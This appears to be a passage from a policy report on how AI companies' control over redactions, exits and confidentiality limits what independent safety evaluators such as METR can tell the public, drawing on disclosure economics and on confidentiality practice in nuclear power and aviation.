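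The report could still omit findings. Any company could leave the project before approving its disclosures, without METR telling anyone. A company that stayed could redact or anonymise information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective. The report left out several interesting details that supported its main claims, without noting their removal.

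METR also chose to withhold some things. It wrote that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies influenced both the exit option and which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

A careful editor would cut a claim that is weak and irrelevant. But METR mentions no similar rule for flattering claims, so the cuts probably made the companies look slightly better overall. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, since a legislator or customer might reasonably want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

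METR stood by its conclusions and openly stated these limits, but summaries of the work can easily omit such caveats. METR's *Progress Report*, a six-page update for its supporters, calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind. It lists the main conclusions but leaves out the exit option and the redactions.

### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that companies may reveal unflattering facts even when no law requires it. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally common. A company can prove its quality at no cost or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

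If every company stays silent, buyers assume the average quality, 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 therefore gain by disclosing. Once they do, buyers realise that a silent company must have a 1, 2 or 3, and lower their guess to 2. Now the companies with a 3 want to disclose too, which lowers the guess to 1.5, and then the companies with a 2 follow. Only companies with a 1 have no reason to disclose, so buyers infer that any silent company has a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

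The same reasoning could apply to AI evaluations. If everyone knew that METR had written a private report on a company and that the company refused to release it, readers would assume the worst. A company with mediocre results would therefore do better to publish them.

Unravelling only works if readers know that the company has something to disclose, and a secret exit hides this. A reader who notices that a company is missing from the Frontier Risk Report can't tell whether it withdrew, turned METR down or was never invited.

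To see how much protection this gives, suppose ten companies each have a 20% chance of having a serious safety problem. An evaluator examines five of them. It detects a serious problem 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and any company that receives a bad finding quietly leaves. The report will then omit the five unexamined companies and, on average, 0.7 that left. Of these 5.7 companies, an average of 1.7 will have a serious problem, so a reader should put the probability for any missing company at about 30%. If a company's exit had been public, the reader would have known for certain that it had a serious problem.

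The exit option limits what readers can learn about companies that stay, but to a lesser degree. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all completed the project, so METR's conclusions cover them. But METR may have been gentler because companies could leave, and outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

Real readers may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. A second player then guessed the number and earned more if the guess was accurate, while the first player earned more if the guess was high.

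In theory, the first player should reveal everything except perhaps a 1. In practice, players revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Many guessers weren't sceptical enough about the numbers they couldn't see, so withholding benefited the players who did it, as they had, on average, correctly predicted. Guessers did better with repeated feedback about the true numbers.

Playing a laboratory game for small payments is very different from reading about AI risk as a legislator, and a professional analyst may be warier than the players were. But the players could learn from feedback, while someone who reads a redacted safety report may never find out what was missing, and so has little chance to learn how suspicious to be.

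### Clean reports and flagged reports

Redactions raise a similar problem for companies that stay in. Under the same assumptions as before, 20% of companies have a serious problem, and the evaluator detects 70% of these problems with no false alarms. In 1,000 evaluations, 200 companies have a serious problem and 800 do not. The evaluator catches 140 of the 200 and misses 60.

If nobody can alter the reports, 860 are clean, and 60 of those miss a serious problem. A clean report therefore lowers the probability of a serious problem from 20% to 60/860, or about 7%.

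Now suppose that companies can remove bad findings without notice, and always do. All 1,000 reports look clean, although 200 of the companies have a serious problem, so the probability that a company with a clean report has one stays at 20%. The evaluator still found 140 problems, but the reader has learned nothing. A reader who doesn't know about the removals is worse off, because they will think a clean report lowers the probability to 7%.

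Suppose instead that the evaluator flags every removal. Companies also redact for harmless reasons, such as protecting a trade secret, so assume 30% of the other 860 reports contain a harmless redaction. The evaluator then flags 258 reports with harmless redactions and 140 with redactions that conceal a bad finding, or 398 in total. Of the companies behind these reports, 158 have problems, counting the 140 whose problems the evaluator caught and 18 of the 60 whose problems it missed. A flag therefore raises the probability that a company has a problem to 158/398, or about 40%.

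| What the reader sees | Reports | Companies with a serious problem | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean report that nobody could alter | 860 | 60 | 7% |
| A clean report, when bad findings disappear without notice | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| A report with no flag, when every removal gets one | 602 | 42 | 7% |
| A report with a flag | 398 | 158 | 40% |

A rule that requires a flag for every removal thus makes an unflagged report as informative as one that nobody could alter. A flag is more informative when companies rarely redact for harmless reasons. If only 5% of the other reports had harmless redactions, a flag would raise the probability that the company has something to hide to 78%. If 90% had them, a flag would raise it to 21%. A company with something to hide therefore benefits when other companies redact heavily out of habit.

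An evaluator can solve this problem by also stating whether the missing material affected its conclusions. In the example, readers could then separate the 258 harmless flags from the 140 serious ones. The probability would return to 7% for the harmless group and rise to 100% for the serious one. This assumes that the evaluator is honest and that the company can't influence how the evaluator describes a redaction.

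### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR negotiated a similar arrangement for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the post that METR published on 5 November 2026. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to.

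Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised it. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can examine part of the evidence, an index called AECI that combines a model's results on many tests. Bot Mutiny reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models.

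A sceptic could argue from the published numbers alone that progress had hardly accelerated. METR had other reasons for settling on about two, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table describing what it could not discuss: important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

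Some of the weaker evidence was also published, including informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who feels 12 times faster may still spend days waiting for a training run to finish.

Outsiders nevertheless learned things from the assessment that they could not have learned from released products. The scores of unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these scores make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that.

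Readers have less evidence about whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year, a finding Lorica (2026) singles out as important in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked for one or which candidates it considered.

### One reader's attempt to work backwards

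Cotra, the METR employee who had argued for evidence transparency in September, did not work on the assessment and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI had doubled the company's overall progress.

In Cotra's calculation, a model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on software efficiency. METR had confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so software efficiency would have to improve more than twice as fast as before. Cotra assumes it improves two to three times as fast.

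Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so doubling it through labour alone takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas as they speed up, so they need more and more help to keep the same pace. Cotra estimates a figure of about 10 but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

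This is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but the match is weak evidence because one number comes from emoji votes and the other from a chain of assumptions. Among other things, Anthropic had METR leave out estimates of algorithmic progress, which might have replaced one of those assumptions. Cotra also notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and the whole calculation depends on that attribution.

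Cotra wrote that anyone who carefully read METR's report on the Hugging Face incident could interpret it about as well as Cotra could. By contrast, readers of the Anthropic assessment can follow the argument from the AECI scores and disagree with it, but for much of the rest they have to decide whether to trust METR.

The worked example fits this case only partly. It concerned companies that remove bad findings, whereas METR was free to publish its most alarming conclusions but had to leave out much of the evidence for them. It is also unclear which result would have been bad news for Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Investors may well like rapid progress that worries safety researchers. Anthropic explained the redactions by saying that the information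 could help other developers go faster.

A redaction notice also doesn't cover evidence that nobody collected. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR chose to describe its process as well as its results.

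Anthropic has also withheld the redacted material from legislators. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to the company about the redactions. Pip White, its head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. If the committee had read the full report in private, it could have told the public whether it agreed with METR without revealing the redacted information. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

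### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR published a second document on 5 November, a review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version of that report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version.

Brinsa quotes both versions. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

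Anthropic's public sentence was true if the central estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than 2. The company had also given readers some warning. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its models were reaching the top of the scale on its most concrete tests. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily picture 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

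The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, includes a threshold for a doubling of the pace of progress. The doubling is measured against the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and it counts only if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement almost three months after the August report.

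An evaluator who reads both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can check whether the public one gives a fair impression. METR had done this before, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic shared both drafts. Other reviews have been narrower. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence but did not consider whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out.

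That February report also led to one of METR's sharper public criticisms. In its original review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the published evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

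METR published this review alongside an updated version that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that people read the original. If METR had published only the updated version, readers would not have known how weak the first argument was. Publishing both is an easy way to show what changed after the company saw the criticism.

### Terms that change with each contract

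METR's terms with Anthropic changed within weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed on 20 October that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some details of their method. They had begun the work before Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which promised evaluators deep access and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

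A company's power to veto reviews limits what readers can infer, even if the company never uses it. Readers know that this review was published unchanged, but they can't rule out that a company blocked a harsher one.

OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors contain other restrictions. The terms for its pilot with Transluce give Transluce editorial control, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is allowed to say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

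Apollo Research's pilot relies on attestation, the formal confirmation that Apollo normally needs from OpenAI before publishing what an employee has said.

| Project | Company's power over publication | What readers learn about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Leave silently, or redact its own non-public information | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
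| METR's review of 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR's assessment of 5 November | Redact any non-public information | That redactions took place, and which important evidence METR could not discuss |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Request redactions; no published results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
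| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Refuse to attest to what employees say | That OpenAI refused, if Apollo reports it |

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only for released models. Unlike a redaction, this ban applies whatever Transluce finds, so readers can't infer anything about the internal model from Transluce's silence. In the worked example, a reader who started at 20% would stay there. The ban is less misleading than selective removal, but it withholds findings about the models that outsiders can't test themselves. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will still see these findings, which could therefore influence the company.

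Attestation can catch errors, since an employee may misremember something or know only part of the story. But it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate statement out of the report, at least until Apollo can establish it independently. As with a flagged redaction, what readers can infer from a reported refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses for harmless reasons. If its lawyers refuse almost everything out of caution, readers can infer little from one more refusal. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many statements it submitted and how many OpenAI confirmed.

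Such disclosures are a form of process transparency, in which an evaluator tells readers about its access, terms, funding and redactions. Apollo calls it "meta-transparency". Transluce has promised to document its conditions using the AEF-1 standard. Readers can use this information to tell whether a clean report resembles the 7% case or the 20% case, but they still cannot check the hidden evidence.

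Process transparency also carries a risk for the evaluator. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that decides case by case which redactions to mention will therefore be tempted to leave some out. A contract that required the evaluator to note every redaction, along with its general subject and its effect on the conclusions, would reduce that temptation. The evaluator would also not have to single out a particular company for criticism.

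## When confidentiality may serve safety better

An evaluator that has found a reliable way around a model's safeguards would be reckless to publish the instructions, so it has a good reason to leave them out of its report. A reader who notices the gap may still reasonably suspect a bad result.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or helps someone cause it. Several of Bostrom's categories fit reports on AI. A data hazard is a dangerous detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. For example, knowing that a fission bomb is possible can prompt a capable team to work on one. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public, because attackers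 have many methods to choose from and an expert who picks out the most promising saves them a long search. A report that ranked a company's safeguards from strongest to weakest would save attackers that search.

Publication can also make people less frank. Bostrom cites research on the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. After the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings in the 1990s, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. The transcripts appear only after five years, so even distant publicity may have discouraged members from speaking freely. Staff at an AI company who expect an evaluator to quote their messages may likewise stop putting their doubts in writing, which would leave the evaluator with less evidence.

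### When publishing helps the defender

The same publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe the factors that determine which side gains more. Publication helps attackers most when they have the skill to use the information but would not have found it themselves. Defenders gain if a fix exists and they can distribute it cheaply.

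Suppose a flaw would cause damage H if attackers knew of it and nobody had fixed it. If researchers keep it secret, attackers find it anyway with probability p, so the expected damage is pH. If researchers publish it, every attacker knows of it, but defenders prevent a share s of the damage, leaving (1 − s)H. Publication therefore reduces the expected damage if s + p is more than 1.

For a typical software flaw, p might be 0.6 and s might be 0.9. Publication then cuts the expected damage from 60% of H to 10%. For a new kind of fraud that is hard to prevent, p might be 0.4 and s only 0.2. Publication then doubles the expected damage from 40% of H to 80%.

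Shevlane and Dafoe give examples of disclosures that are easy to defend against and others that are not. When a software flaw is published, the company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master-key locks. The case for publishing is weaker still for uranium enrichment, because knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

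Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI often resembled physical locks, whose flaws are hard to fix, more than software, which can be patched. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. That attack works because people recognise one another by voice, and no patch can change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They also rejected the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same result. They said researchers should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

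This is a strong argument for withholding methods of attack, but it covers only part of what an evaluator writes. An attacker learns almost nothing, for example, from a finding that a company ignored warnings from its own staff. Shevlane and Dafoe also deliberately left out the other benefits of openness, and acknowledged that it helps outsiders hold laboratories to account.

### MIRI's private research

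MIRI withheld far more than methods of attack. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI's research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares, who then ran MIRI, feared that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought some insights would be safe to share, such as one like interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding errors in a calculation and does nothing to make it faster. Others might be like probability theory, which cannot itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would have.

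He also thought secrecy would make the research go faster. MIRI's staff had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He thought outsiders would not miss much, because the early ideas were too confused to be useful to them.

Soares expected confidentiality to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get outside criticism. Some critics argued that donors could not distinguish secret progress from no progress. An organisation might also enjoy believing that it had exciting secrets. Large donors could have read the work in confidence and vouched for it to smaller ones, but MIRI announced no such arrangement.

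Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported Soares's judgement that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI had kept its largest donors despite the secrecy, and Open Philanthropy alone gave it about $4.4 million in 2020. MIRI (2024) says it began to pull back from alignment research at the end of that year. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* sets out the advocacy that replaced this research, the kind of outreach that Soares had been content to leave to others in 2018.

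The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, since MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most of the alignment research that other groups were publishing. But secrecy made the failure less useful, because outsiders had little to examine. With more information, they might have been able to tell which of Soares's three explanations was right, or at least have avoided the same failed approach.

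### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The newer American standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

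A private warning to one software company would not have been enough here, because many organisations have to replace their encryption and each needs a reason to hurry. They need to know the problem exists, but they can adopt the new standards without knowing how to exploit the old ones. The companies announced the weaknesses but kept the methods secret because they were trying to raise awareness without giving attackers much help.

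The announcement helps attackers somewhat, since they now know there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI implied that this help was modest when they noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. In the calculation above, they think p is already high.

The secrecy has had drawbacks for outsiders. The companies named no algorithm, so a bank cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two official notices of 2 December that seemed to disagree. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the same agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

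Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This check is useful because the agency does not sell AI. But without the dates, outsiders cannot check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses promptly. Safety is also a weaker reason for withholding the dates than for withholding the methods, although the dates might hint at how much work the discovery took.

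### Private ratings for nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry keeps its regular safety reviews private. Its companies set up a non-profit, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. In the accident, a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, without serious harm, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

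About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant to watch people at work, usually for two weeks. Some of the team come from other companies' plants. If they find a large enough gap between the plant's practice and the industry's standards, they write it up as an area for improvement. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the reports or the ratings.

Information moves much more freely inside the industry. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Place describes a digital platform that lets a company compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

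INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, and relies heavily on pressure from fellow executives. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chief executives meet several times a year and must attend a meeting about the plant evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about its coal-fired units.

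The executives have money at stake in one another's performance. If an accident costs more than a plant's own liability insurance covers, federal law requires every reactor operator to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer for damage to the plants themselves, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A bad rating can therefore raise a company's premiums even though the public never hears of it.

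Supporters of the system say that engineers speak more frankly to visiting colleagues when they know the conversation will stay private. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for access to INPO reports held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. In 1992 an appeals court let the NRC keep the reports secret, largely because companies might otherwise stop supplying such information voluntarily.

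The industry's record has improved greatly since INPO was founded. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns have become much rarer. But all the operators joined INPO, so nobody can compare its members with similar companies outside it. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and changes to electricity markets later gave owners more reason to keep their reactors running. NEI, the industry's trade association, credits several causes in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), including INPO, a strong regulator and the companies' own safety culture. The record is what one would expect if private review worked, but it can't show how much INPO contributed.

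The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a more direct example of what this pressure can achieve. INPO had privately criticised its management for years, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president sent the owner a scathing letter the following January, and within months the company's chairman and president had both left. Private pressure helped to remove them, but only after a public regulator had shut the reactors. Until then, people living nearby had no way to learn what INPO knew.

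An INPO for AI would lack much of this support. The NRC has inspectors stationed at every nuclear plant who can read INPO's reports there, but no American regulator can inspect a frontier AI company in this way. In GAO (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, the two congressmen who requested it called INPO's evaluations a potentially useful source for the NRC. The NRC and INPO have since jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

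INPO is also less independent than the AI Evaluator Forum would accept. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* described a board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member companies. This may be tolerable in an industry whose members must help pay for one another's accidents and, in INPO's early years, seldom competed for customers. Frontier AI companies compete fiercely and have no such shared liability, so a board of their chief executives would have much less reason to be strict.

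### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation handles confidentiality differently. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They had reported it to United, which warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

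The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for most of it.

NASA's report form has a detachable strip with the sender's name and contact details. Analysts read the report, look for urgent hazards and sometimes telephone the sender with questions. NASA then stamps the strip and posts it back, so the sender has proof of having reported and NASA no longer has the name. The analysts also remove or blur details that might identify someone, such as the airline and the exact date. They add many of the reports to a database that anyone can search, and they send alerts about dangerous equipment or procedures to the FAA and others who can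 act.

The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report a violation only if it was inadvertent, they reported it within ten days, and they had no violation on their record in the previous five years. It can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

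NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The scheme has clearly persuaded people to report, but its effect on accidents is harder to measure. The number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens, because people choose what to send in and have a special reason to report mistakes the FAA might punish. Airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but airliners also gained instruments that warn pilots when they are getting too close to the ground, which the FAA began to require after the same crash in Virginia.

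Denmark provides better evidence that people report more mistakes when they are protected. In 2001 it promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment for mistakes they reported. They had filed about 15 reports the previous year, and filed about 980 in the first year of the new system. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't be attributed to protection alone.

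NASA's aviation system publishes mistakes but withholds the names of people who report them, whereas INPO keeps the mistakes from the public too. The aviation system is a poor precedent for a company that wants to withhold findings about itself, but a better one for protecting the company's staff, who would have reason to use such a scheme after the dismissals at OpenAI. Removing names might not hide who had reported a problem, however, because perhaps a dozen people would know about a particular fault in an unreleased model, while thousands of pilots fly similar flights. AI staff also mainly fear their employer, and a regulator's promise not to punish them would not stop it from firing them.

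### Keeping the method secret but not the failure

A company can keep a finding secret to avoid embarrassment as easily as to protect the public from harm. Bostrom himself warned that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. If a company says that a finding is too dangerous to publish, readers cannot check that claim without seeing the finding.

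Claims that publication would help rivals are the hardest to judge. Anthropic made such a claim to justify its redactions in METR's November assessment. Someone who fears a race to build powerful AI will see it as a safety reason, but the secrecy also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage.

Several compromises would let an evaluator withhold dangerous details without giving the company a free choice:

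| Compromise | Who sees the full findings first | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release after a fixed delay | The company | Everything, later | Of little use if no fix exists |
| Full report to the board | The company's directors | A summary or redacted version | Directors may share the company's interests |
| Full report to a regulator | Public officials | A summary or redacted version | The regulator needs expertise and legal powers |
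| FAR.AI's rule | FAR.AI and its client | Findings that are neither clearly dangerous nor confidential | FAR.AI judges the danger, and its contracts may still restrict it |

Delaying publication works well for software flaws, because the company can distribute a fix before most attackers learn of the problem. Security researchers often set a deadline of about 90 days, since the company may never fix the flaw without one. Delay is less useful for a whole model. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages during 2019 because it was concerned that people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version before the staged release was complete.

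Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors give full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A board can order fixes, but a regulator can better judge whether a company is withholding findings to avoid embarrassment, because it has no stake in the company's sales. The regulator would need a legal right to the report, since Anthropic has already refused to show the unredacted METR assessment to a parliamentary committee. It would probably also need protection from requests to release the report, like the protection the NRC won in 1992.

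*We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI's policy, rightly permits withholding information for safety but not for a company's commercial benefit. This rule would exclude the commercial half of Anthropic's reason for withholding information. The policy also says that FAR.AI may approach oversight bodies when warranted. But FAR.AI's non-disclosure agreements make the rule weakest for unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

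Evaluators could make any of these arrangements harder to abuse by withholding only the instructions for an attack and publishing how serious it was, when they told the company and whether the company had fixed the flaw. Where even the timing was sensitive, as Anthropic and OpenAI evidently thought it was for the cryptographic weaknesses, a regulator could check the dates in private and tell the public whether the company had acted promptly.

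## Whether exposure has changed what AI companies do

Publicly disclosing a fault in an AI system can help attackers and rivals. Supporters of disclosure accept that risk mainly because they expect companies to behave better after outsiders expose them.

A company might ignore a published finding, or rewrite its safety policy but go on training models as before, leaving its systems no safer. If a company adds a safeguard a few months after an evaluator criticises it, the reason may still be a new law, an accident or a competitor's example. To measure the effect of exposure, one would compare how much exposed companies changed with how much similar, unexposed companies changed over the same period.

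Few cases let us separate the effect of exposure from what the company would have done anyway, so it helps to grade the evidence. An effect is shown if there is a reasonable comparison, or if the company's own words or actions tie the change directly to the finding. It is plausible if the timing and content fit but something else could explain the change equally well. It is unsupported if nothing connects the change to the finding, or if the change would probably have come anyway.

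### Face analysis before and after Gender Shades

The best-designed study of the question is older than today's chatbots. In May 2017, for a study called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products were sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was called Face++. The researchers used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but got between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women wrong.

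Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies a version of their paper without company names in December 2017, then published the full paper, with names, in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, a small firm.

| Product | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
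|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the Gender Shades paper, and Microsoft and Megvii took about six months. IBM and Microsoft referred to the paper when they announced their updates.

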